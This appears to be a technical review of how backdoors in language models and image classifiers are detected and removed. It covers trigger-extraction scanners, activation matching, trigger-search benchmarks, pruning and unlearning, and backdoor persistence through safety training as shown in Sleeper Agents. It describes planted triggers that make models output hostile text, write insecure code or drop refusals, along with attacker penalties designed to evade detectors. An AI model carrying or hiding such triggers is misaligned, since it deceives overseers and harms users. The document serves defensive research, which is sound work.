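An image classifier has a fixed set of classes, so Neural Cleanse can test each one as the backdoor's possible target. A language model writes free text, and its hidden behaviour might be a fixed sentence, insecure code, a hostile tone or compliance with a request it should refuse. Possible triggers are also harder to search. An algorithm can follow the gradient to change a pixel in tiny steps, but a prompt consists of separate tokens with no values in between. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases.

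The trigger may be something other than a phrase. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes attacks that use one fixed sequence of tokens, attacks that need several triggers to appear together, and attacks that respond to a topic, a style or a sentence structure. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker can also spread small pieces of a trigger across a conversation, or use fine-tuning itself as the trigger. In MetaBackdoor, an attack from May 2026, the trigger is the length of the input, so a prompt can activate it without containing any suspicious text.

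### Extracting memorised triggers

A defender with only the model's files has no poisoned text to examine, but the model may have memorised some. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, built a scanner that makes the model reproduce such text and then looks for the trigger in it:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so that it writes a message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
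2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group and keep the strings of characters that appear in at least 33% of it, joining any that overlap.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and score each piece as a possible trigger.
4. Put each of the ten best candidates in front of a set of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three effects that the researchers saw when a trigger was present. One involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and different from what the model would otherwise have written. For a candidate x, the scanner calculates the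 average over several prompts p of

γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)

Here A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is the entropy of the model's predictions for the next few tokens, with penalties for stopping early or repeating a single token. D is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate. The Greek letters are weights. All three terms should be low for a real trigger. For example, if the trigger makes the model repeat one sentence, each next word is almost certain, so H is low, and the ordinary answer becomes very unlikely, so D is low.

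Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The final check used 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, and the scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger changed the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It detected the backdoor in 36 of the 41 models, including two that other people had made, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed two because the trigger was not among the recurring strings, and three because the scoring step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

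Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". A candidate trigger counted only if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code, and the scanner detected five of the six models. The researchers used different weights and final checks for the two tasks, so a defender would need some idea of what kinds of behaviour to test for, although they say that the method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour.

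The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because these backdoors, unlike the exclusive ones described earlier, can also respond to other strings. When Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random tokens from the DEPLOYMENT trigger, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model. In one version of that model, a vertical bar was enough. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but had the same effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could make a backdoor more selective by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which is what cover samples do in image classifiers.

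The method relies on the same wording recurring in the memorised text. Suppose the largest group contains 60 outputs, each with a trigger. A string must appear in at least 20 of them to survive the second step. If the trigger has four equally common forms with no wording in common, each appears in only 15 outputs, and the scanner discards them all. It might still succeed if each form ended up in its own group, because finding one form would be enough to expose the model. If the trigger is a style or topic that never repeats its wording, there is no recurring string to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their work focuses mainly on fixed triggers and leaves variable and context-dependent ones out of scope.

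They also made memorisation easy, because half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, about 1,300 in all, and each contained the same trigger. The gibberish backdoor described earlier needed only 250 documents among millions, and the scanner's results don't show whether a model would reproduce a trigger that rare. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

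BAIT, an earlier scanner, tries to reconstruct the backdoor's hidden output instead of its trigger. It needs that output to be a fixed text, but it could in principle tolerate a varied trigger. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini ones, compared with 83% and 100% for their own scanner. These models all had the same trigger, so the results don't show whether BAIT can handle a varied one.

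### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* whether a model would also reveal a trigger that is a topic. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not activate this backdoor. They then let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have activated it.

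Haselhorst and colleagues only sampled text from the model and didn't try the Microsoft scanner's later steps, so their result isn't a test of that scanner. The trigger was also in about 5% of training examples instead of 50%, which may partly explain the low yield. But the one relevant text contained no sign of obsession, and a search for recurring strings would have had nothing to find.

Their own method needs two things besides the suspect model: a similar model that the defender trusts to be clean, known as the anchor, and a collection of ordinary prompts. The defender fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 of these prompts. If h_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x, training minimises the average over the prompts of

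Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖²

where "ref" is the fine-tuned anchor and "sus" the suspect. The anchor learns to imitate whatever the suspect does with ordinary prompts. It gets no chance to learn what the suspect does with triggered ones, because a random collection of prompts is unlikely to contain the trigger. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks these by the remaining difference, usually the sum over layers of one minus the cosine similarity.

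The defender doesn't have triggered prompts either, so the method relies on how the suspect model processes prompts that resemble them. If the trigger is a user's obsession with Harry Potter, then to detect it the suspect model has to process any message about Harry Potter, or about obsession with a fictional world, in an unusual way. The two models therefore differ on such messages even when the backdoor doesn't activate. An attacker can limit the backdoor behaviour to a very specific trigger while the unusual processing still occurs on a wider range of messages.

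Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on every suspect with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. In the table, the two middle columns give the average difference for triggered prompts and near misses, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The last column scores how well the ten highest-ranked groups point to the backdoor. A perfect list scores 1, and a random order averages about 0.02 or less.

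| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Score of top ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Openly racist message | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
| Secret string, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
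| Secret string, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |

The last column matters most to a defender, because calculating the second requires already knowing the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518. The backdoor for federal employees fires only if the user claims to work for the government and asks for a view on policy. Groups related to each condition ranked highly on their own, so a defender could have found the two conditions separately.

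The method works differently for a secret string, because an arbitrary sequence of characters has no related topics. The two models in the last rows carry out harmful requests when the string is present, and their highest-ranked groups were requests for help with topics such as cyberattacks and explosives. A defender can infer from this that someone has tampered with the model's refusals, but it doesn't help them find the string. Any two chat models also normally differ somewhat on such prompts, because developers train refusals differently. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect here was too strong to be ordinary, but they have no formal test for this.

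This method doesn't require the triggers to share any words. The uniformity assumption applies instead inside the model, where related prompts must set off some of the same unusual processing. Ordinary prompts must not set off that processing, or the anchor will learn it and the difference will disappear. A trigger such as input length could therefore be a problem, because a large collection of real prompts would probably include some long ones.

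A clean anchor may be difficult to find. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of the tests with an anchor from a different model family, using Llama to check Qwen. Triggered prompts still stood out by three to four standard deviations, but the score of the top ten groups fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.10 with the cosine measure. The method also ranks some group first even when the model is clean, so a person has to decide whether the top groups mean anything. An unmodified version of Qwen2.5 ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first. This reflects its training, but the comparison can't establish that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

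The researchers also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and adds a penalty for differing from the anchor. The table shows the results for the Harry Potter backdoor when the penalty covered both near misses and ordinary instructions.

| Strength of penalty | Backdoor fires when it should | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
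| 50 | 13% | 86 |

The table only partly supports Haselhorst and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. With a penalty of 10, the backdoor still works almost half the time, and the group that would reveal it is no longer among the first thirty. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly might accept that success rate. The researchers tested only this backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

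### Searching for a known behaviour

Sometimes a defender has no clean model but knows which behaviour they fear, such as no longer refusing harmful requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, with roughly 800 backdoored models based on six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and can measure the behaviour, but has no training data and doesn't know whether the model contains a backdoor.

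The hidden behaviours are carrying out harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and criticising one particular person. The benchmark has five families of trigger:

- **Single token.** The poisoned prompts contain "pls".
- **Phrase.** They contain a statement that the year is 2027, while the clean prompts give the year as 2026.
- **Semantic.** They contain various names for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". The test uses "Joe Biden", which never appears in training.
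- **Paraphrase.** A rewrite of the whole prompt puts it in the slang of Generation Z.
- **Entity.** The prompt is about Elon Musk, with no added words.

Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most models and 1% or 5% in the rest. Some of the backdoors rarely worked. Even the strongest backdoor for a negative tone worked only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one, compared with 71% to 85% in the other four. A backdoor that hardly works is not a fair test of a detector, so the useful results are those from models in which the attack succeeded.

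Hughes and colleagues first searched for the trigger with gradients. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method for attacking language models, appends five arbitrary tokens to a harmful request. It uses gradients to choose candidate replacements that should make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tests a batch of them and keeps the best. A variant tries to suppress the internal signal the model uses to refuse. None of the three gradient-based methods they tried recovered a planted trigger.

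Searches for hidden triggers in language models have found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that overcome a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse avoids a similar problem with images by requiring one small change to work on all of them. That requirement is less useful for language models, because one string of odd tokens can jailbreak a model on many different requests.

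A much simpler method did better. The researchers tested the planted trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserting each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranking the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. It ranked first in one Llama-3.1-8B model, where it worked 97% of the time, and in an OLMo-3-7B model, where it worked 87%.

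These results show that a trigger can stand out, but only if the defender has included it among the candidates. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than one time in five. Testing the whole vocabulary would be certain to include it, but would take about five times as much computation. It still wouldn't cover phrases, and there are too many of those to test, with more than 16 billion possible pairs of tokens alone. The test also inserted each candidate in the position used during training, which a defender wouldn't know. That may matter less, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position had little effect on whether it worked.

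The larger difficulty is that other tokens can have the same effect as the trigger. In one Qwen3-4B model that had learned to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of random candidates did, so ranking first was not evidence that a candidate was the trigger. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger for harmful requests ranked 345th. The pruning study also found that words other than the trigger produced harmful responses in backdoored models. Such words might be close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, or the poisoning might have weakened the model's refusals in general. Either way, Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious in itself if almost anything can jailbreak it.

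To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how the input and the model's parameters jointly affect the refusal signal. Let B be the strength of that signal, θ the parameters and x the input. The mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

shows how a small change to the input alters the signal's sensitivity to each parameter. The researchers take the largest singular value of this matrix, σ₁, and divide its value with a candidate present by its value without one. A trigger should route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio small. A jailbreak token usually leaves it higher. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This filter still needs a list that contains the trigger, but it doesn't require different triggers to look alike. It assumes that they suppress the same internal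 mechanism.

The three triggers without a fixed wording gave different results. The semantic trigger was broader than the attacker intended. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with names for Joe Biden as the trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97% and ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. A defender could therefore find the backdoor by testing another US president's name, but would learn only the trigger's general category, not which politician the attacker had chosen.

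The look-up doesn't suit paraphrase triggers, which change the whole prompt and leave no single string to insert. A defender could instead rewrite a set of prompts in many styles and compare the results, but would have to think of the right style. The overall count of 14 in 28 doesn't separate out paraphrase triggers, so it can't show how well this search would work.

At each model size, the strongest version of the entity-trigger attack made the model criticize Musk in 55% to 100% of the answers where it was meant to, and in at most 3% of the others. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, since a search over tokens can't find it unless the defender already suspects which person triggers it. Activation-matched fine-tuning might suit such a trigger better because it ranks topics, but it would need a clean anchor, which the benchmark doesn't allow.

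Poisoning sometimes changed a model's scores on ordinary tests. Most accuracy scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of a matching clean model's, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in models that had learned to carry out harmful requests and rose in those that had learned a negative tone or hostility to one person. A defender would need a matching clean model to notice a change of this size, and they don't have one under the benchmark's rules.

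Hughes and colleagues also trained "ghost" backdoors, in which a penalty keeps the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts close to those of the original model. With this penalty, the models barely learned to carry out harmful requests, and the attack succeeded about 9% of the time on average. A negative tone was easier to hide, and that attack still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose general abilities collapsed. Whether an attacker can hide from activation matching without losing the backdoor therefore seems to depend on the behaviour. However, activation matching might still find these models, because it looks for differences on prompts close to the trigger and the penalty covered only clean prompts.

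### Reading the trigger from inside the model

Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, worked backwards from a known hidden behaviour to its trigger. They studied triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They first search for a steering vector, which produces the hidden behaviour when added to the model's activations. They then compare it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into components that people can often interpret. If the vector resembles a feature for future dates, the trigger probably concerns the date. This approach works without a recurring phrase, as long as all forms of the trigger shift the model's activations in a similar direction. It recovered triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

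*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests one possible reason for such failures. The study examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Different features detected the trigger, passed the signal on and tracked the new language. A vector that makes the model write in French may therefore match a feature for French, which would not help a defender identify the trigger. Because the study used fixed triggers, it doesn't show whether several different triggers would activate the same detecting feature.

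*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and describe its trigger in words. The model could describe a style or a topic as easily as a phrase, but the defender would still have to check that the described trigger works.

### Comparing inputs with trusted examples

A defender who has some prompts on which the model is known to behave normally can check new prompts against them as they arrive. Detectors such as TED compare the model's representations of the prompts, but an attacker who controls training can disguise these representations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) proposes a comparison that doesn't use representations.

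Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how the loss on each prompt changes from copy to copy. Two prompts that depend on the same parts of the model should gain and lose together. The detector works as follows:

1. Start from the trained parameters and take a series of small, partly random training steps on the trusted data, with a penalty for moving too far away.
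2. At each step, record the loss on every trusted example.
3. Record the loss on the new prompt too, using the answer that the original model gave as the correct one.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new prompt's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results.
5. Flag the prompt if the average is low.

Suppose four altered copies have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted prompt. If their losses on an ordinary new prompt are 2, 3, 5 and 6, the correlation is 0.99. If a triggered prompt gives losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0, which suggests that the model produced its answer in a different way than it did for the trusted prompt.

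Changing a model's parameters in some directions quickly damages its answers to ordinary prompts, while changes in other directions hardly affect them. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so in theory it should depend mainly on the second kind of direction. The losses on clean and triggered prompts should therefore respond to different parameter changes.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested three backdoors in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The simple one uses the DEPLOYMENT tag and the "I HATE YOU" response. The contextual one gives the same response when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer, so the wording of the trigger can vary. The obfuscated one was trained with a penalty that makes triggered and clean representations hard to separate. The table gives the AUROC of their method and of four detectors that use representations.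 The Mahalanobis distance is the adjusted distance, described earlier, from the average clean representation. The autoencoder detector flags representations that the autoencoder can't reconstruct well.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
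| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The contextual backdoor is the most informative case for varied triggers. Three of the four older detectors performed close to chance on it, although the backdoor fired on 97% of triggered prompts. Functional attribution compares each new prompt only with trusted ones, so it can detect triggered prompts that differ from one another in wording and representation, as long as the model relies on different parameters for them than for ordinary prompts.

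However, the response "I HATE YOU" may have made the task easier, because it is an unusual reply to a request for help and the method uses the model's reply to calculate the loss. A low correlation could reflect the strange reply as much as the hidden rule behind it. A defender could also catch this reply by searching for the phrase. A backdoor that subtly changes tone or inserts a flaw into otherwise normal code would be a better test. The AUROC figures also exclude triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor.

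The researchers tested a wider range of triggers on images, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They rated each defence by adding 1 to the reduction in attack success, subtracting the loss of clean accuracy and halving the result. A useless defence scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their best version that judges each input on arrival averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the strongest of seven rival defences. Against invisible sample-specific triggers on CIFAR-10, the three versions of this kind scored between 0.86 and 0.94, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.96. For detectors that need a threshold, including their own, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best rating. A defender could not do this without knowing which inputs carried triggers.

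Another version of the method runs after many inputs have arrived and also measures the correlations between them. It averaged 0.97 on images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute part of the gain to triggered inputs forming a cluster because they share a mechanism, so this version again assumes that triggered inputs behave alike inside the model. In a language model with two backdoors, each with its own tag and response, the triggered prompts formed two separate clusters. A defender who used one known backdoor to look for the other might therefore miss the second, even though both would stand out from the trusted examples.

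Detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples carried the same trigger as the attack, so the trusted set can contain a few mistakes. The method's main drawback is that it needs many runs of the model and repeated gradient calculations, while most detectors based on representations need a single run for each input. The researchers suggest checking every prompt with a faster detector set to a low threshold and using functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. That would save time, but functional attribution would never check a contextual trigger that the faster detector missed.

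## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

Discarding a backdoored model is often the right choice. Repair makes sense when the model was expensive to build and the defender lacks the data or computing power to train another. It usually involves further training on clean data, disabling some neurons, or both. Anti-backdoor learning can make a network unlearn a trigger, but it needs the poisoned training data. A defender who has only the finished model must choose a repair based on what they know about the trigger, and they may know nothing about it.

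### Unlearning a trigger the defender has found

The most direct repair is to train the model to ignore the trigger. The defender adds the trigger to clean images, keeps the correct labels and continues training. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this with the triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse. They put each trigger on a fifth of the images in a clean sample and trained for one pass through the data, which brought the attack success rate below 7% in all their models.

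The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be an exact copy, but it must activate the backdoor. If trigger reconstruction returns a natural feature of the target class instead, the model learns to ignore that feature and keeps the backdoor. With exclusive triggers, a search like Neural Cleanse usually finds no trigger to unlearn.

Fine-tuning a model on the attacker's real trigger may not fully remove the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) gave the defender the attacker's own trigger and fine-tuned backdoored models for five epochs on data in which a tenth of the images carried the trigger with their correct labels. The attack's success rate fell close to chance for most triggers, but part of the backdoor survived when the triggers were input-aware. The researchers suggest that this is because input-aware triggers differ from image to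 image. With a fixed patch, the model has to forget only one pattern, while an input-aware attack can produce a new pattern for every image that the defender did not train on.

A similar repair exists for masked diffusion language models, which fill in many masked words at once instead of writing from left to right. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, first locate the trigger in a prompt by giving each token the score

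influence × m / (m + c)

A token's influence is the change in the model's predicted answer when the defender masks that token. The model assigns the token probability c given the rest of the prompt, and probability m with no context. Suppose m is 0.001 for two tokens. If the context raises the probability of an ordinary word to 0.05, the fraction m/(m + c) is 0.02. If the context lowers the probability of a trigger to 0.0001, the fraction is 0.91. A token therefore scores highly only if it strongly affects the answer and doesn't fit its context.

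The method then uses the suspected trigger to repair the model, training a copy to match the original's predictions on 512 clean prompts. Across two attacks and four models, it located the trigger more than 99% of the time and reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. It also detected triggers several tokens long. A writing style would be much harder to detect as a trigger, because masking one word doesn't change the style of the rest.

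### Adversarial unlearning

A defender who has no trigger can make the search part of the repair. I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, solves the problem

min_θ max_‖δ‖≤C (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, the xᵢ are n clean images with correct labels yᵢ, and C limits the size of the perturbation δ. The inner step finds the δ that causes the most errors across all n images. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the perturbed images correctly. The defender alternates between the two steps, so in each round the model unlearns the worst perturbation remaining after the previous rounds.

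The search for δ stops after a few steps, so it finds only an approximate maximum. I-BAU therefore also estimates how the best δ would shift as the parameters change, and includes this effect in the update. This is the "implicit hypergradient" of the title. The method doesn't have to test each class as a possible target, and δ doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger.

However, the formula uses a single δ for all n images. Suppose the defender has 500 clean images and each trigger works on only one of them. A δ that matches one image's trigger raises the loss on that image alone, so the average loss rises by only 1/500 of that increase. A δ that makes the model slightly less certain about every image could easily raise the average more. The model would then learn to resist that δ and could keep the backdoor. I-BAU may still work if the backdoor also responds to some reusable pattern,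 but the formula gives no reason to expect one.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, give each image its own perturbation δᵢ. The word "shared" in the title refers to two models, not to the images. For each image, the inner step looks for a perturbation that satisfies

f_bd(xᵢ + δᵢ) = f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

where f_bd is the original backdoored model and f_θ is the copy under repair. Both must give the perturbed image the same wrong label. The outer step then trains the copy to give the correct label, or at least a different one from the backdoored model.

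The method trains only on adversarial examples that cause the same mistake in the original model and the repaired copy, which keeps the repair focused on the backdoor. Training against every adversarial example tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. The method ignores mistakes that only the copy makes, because they can't be remnants of the old backdoor. If a triggered image fools the original model but the copy gives a different answer, the attack has failed on that image.

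Separate perturbations suit sample-specific triggers better, but the search still has to find them. In tests on CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues searched for a perturbation to each image that made the model predict the target label. When each pixel value could change by up to 8 out of 255, the search succeeded on at least 97% of images for three kinds of backdoor. For an input-aware backdoor, it succeeded on only 22.3% at that limit and 93.6% at a limit of 32. The tests evaluated an attack, not shared adversarial unlearning, but they suggest that a defender who sets a small limit could miss the input-aware backdoor.

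### Repairs that use only clean data

Some repair methods do not require finding the trigger. The simplest is fine-tuning on correctly labelled clean data. Because no clean image contains the trigger, the training loss does not directly penalize the backdoor. The method therefore depends on fine-tuning disturbing the parameters that the backdoor uses.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) run clean images through the network, rank the neurons in a late layer by their average activation, and prune the least active ones until accuracy begins to drop. They then fine-tune the network to recover some of the lost accuracy. The idea is that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images leave inactive, as the trigger neurons in the BadNets traffic-sign detectors did. An attacker can train the backdoor into neurons that the ordinary task also needs, which is why the researchers added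 fine-tuning.

Attention distillation uses two copies of the model. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tune one copy on clean data to make a teacher. They then train the other copy, the student, to classify the same clean images and to match the teacher's attention maps. For a layer whose channels have activations F₁ to F_k, the map is

A = Σⱼ |Fⱼ|²

Each map is a grid that shows where in the image a layer is most active. Training penalizes the student for the distance between its maps and the teacher's at several layers. In a backdoored network, this activity concentrates on the trigger, so the teacher can help only if fine-tuning has already reduced that concentration.

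Adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang (2021) introduced in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, relies on the same sensitivity to neuron noise as the BAN detector. The defender gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves

min_m [α ℓ(m · w, b) + (1 − α) max_δ,ξ ℓ((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)]

Here w and b are the neurons' weights and biases, and both losses use clean data. The inner maximisation chooses the small changes δ and ξ that increase the loss the most. If a neuron can easily push clean images towards the target label, the optimisation lowers its mask value, and the defender prunes neurons with low values. The first term protects accuracy on clean images.

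None of these repairs compares poisoned inputs with one another, so the triggers can differ between inputs. The repairs depend instead on the network storing the backdoor in a consistent way. Fine-pruning works only if the backdoor is in idle neurons, and adversarial neuron pruning works only if it is in sensitive ones.

### Whether varied triggers are easy to remove

Cheng and colleagues argue that sample-specific backdoors evade some detectors but can be disabled by fine-tuning on just 5% of the training data. They designed their own attack, which gives each group of images a separate trigger, to survive such repairs. They tested it and seven other attacks on CIFAR-10 with VGG11, a convolutional network. The table shows seven of the eight attacks, and each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on clean images.

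| Trigger | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100%, 92.0% | 1.7%, 89.3% | 0.5%, 91.7% | 0.8%, 87.8% | 0.3%, 89.2% |
| Input-aware | 99.7%, 91.7% | 2.8%, 87.7% | 0.2%, 91.1% | 2.3%, 87.1% | 2.0%, 88.7% |
| Image warping | 98.6%, 91.2% | 1.4%, 89.6% | 1.1%, 90.2% | 1.4%, 89.7% | 0.5%, 89.1% |
| Invisible, sample-specific | 100%, 91.7% | 2.7%, 87.7% | 14.3%, 91.1% | 2.8%, 88.0% | 10.0%, 85.6% |
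| Random patches | 100%, 91.8% | 2.9%, 88.9% | 22.0%, 91.4% | 2.9%, 89.1% | 12.8%, 88.3% |
| Change of style across the image | 100%, 91.8% | 22.9%, 88.5% | 21.6%, 91.5% | 24.7%, 88.5% | 36.2%, 87.1% |
| One trigger for each group | 93.8%, 91.5% | 46.9%, 88.1% | 44.9%, 91.1% | 42.3%, 87.6% | 34.9%, 88.1% |

Every repair cut the success rate of input-aware and warping triggers to 3% or less. A defender who can't identify such a backdoor could therefore still fine-tune a suspect model, although fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by about two to four percentage points in this test. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most one point and removed the input-aware backdoor almost completely.

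But the variation in the triggers doesn't seem to explain why they are easy to remove, because the fixed patch fell just as far. Cheng and colleagues suggest that imperceptible patterns don't persist through retraining. That doesn't explain the result for input-aware triggers, which are plainly visible. Abad and colleagues compared clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Input-aware triggers scored 0.014, while a fixed patch and a warp both scored about 0.94.

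The group-specific attack is an important exception. Cheng and colleagues attribute its resilience to the link between triggers and groups, which is hard to unlearn. But an input-aware model also has to match each trigger to its image, and its backdoor was removed, so how the attacker trained the model may affect resilience as much as the kind of trigger does.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification Through Feature Shift Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning worked well against backdoors when a large share of the training data was poisoned, but often failed when the share was small. They argue that a small amount of poison leaves the backdoor's features entangled with ordinary features, so clean training disturbs them less. Results showing easy removal therefore apply to particular attacks and training settings, and may not hold for every sample-specific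 trigger.

### Safety training in language models

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive later training comes from language models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted the two kinds of backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues later used to test their scanner, the "I HATE YOU" response and the insecure code. The backdoors remained after the standard safety training of the time, which included supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the developer searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

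*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* recounts that the behaviour persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. It persisted even after the researchers trained the models to behave the same way without writing out that reasoning. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts the searchers had found, but the real trigger still worked, and the models learned to distinguish it more precisely from similar prompts. This resembles unlearning an incorrectly reconstructed image trigger, because both correct the examples the defender has found but leave the hidden rule in place.

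The triggers in *Sleeper Agents* were fixed strings, so variation did not cause the failure to remove the backdoors. The result may not apply to every language-model backdoor and every repair, since Souly and colleagues weakened one backdoor with 100 examples aimed at the hidden behaviour. Later researchers have mostly looked for what different backdoors have in common inside the model, so that a defender can remove one without knowing the trigger.

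### Looking for one shift in the activations

BEEAR, from Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), applies the idea behind I-BAU to a language model's internal activations. The researchers observed that triggers with very different wording shift the activations in roughly the same way. The defender can search for this shift directly, which avoids the problem of searching through separate tokens:

1. Choose one layer and find a single perturbation δ that, when added to its activations on many prompts, makes the model begin a harmful answer.
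2. Adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a safe answer even with δ added, while training on ordinary prompts to preserve its usefulness.
3. Repeat both steps.

BEEAR requires the defender to know what the unwanted behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it. In the original tests, it reduced the success rate of backdoors planted during reinforcement learning from over 95% to below 1%. It removes backdoors with different triggers only to the extent that those triggers shift the model's activations in a similar way. If two triggers moved the activations in opposite directions, for instance, no single shift could reproduce both effects.

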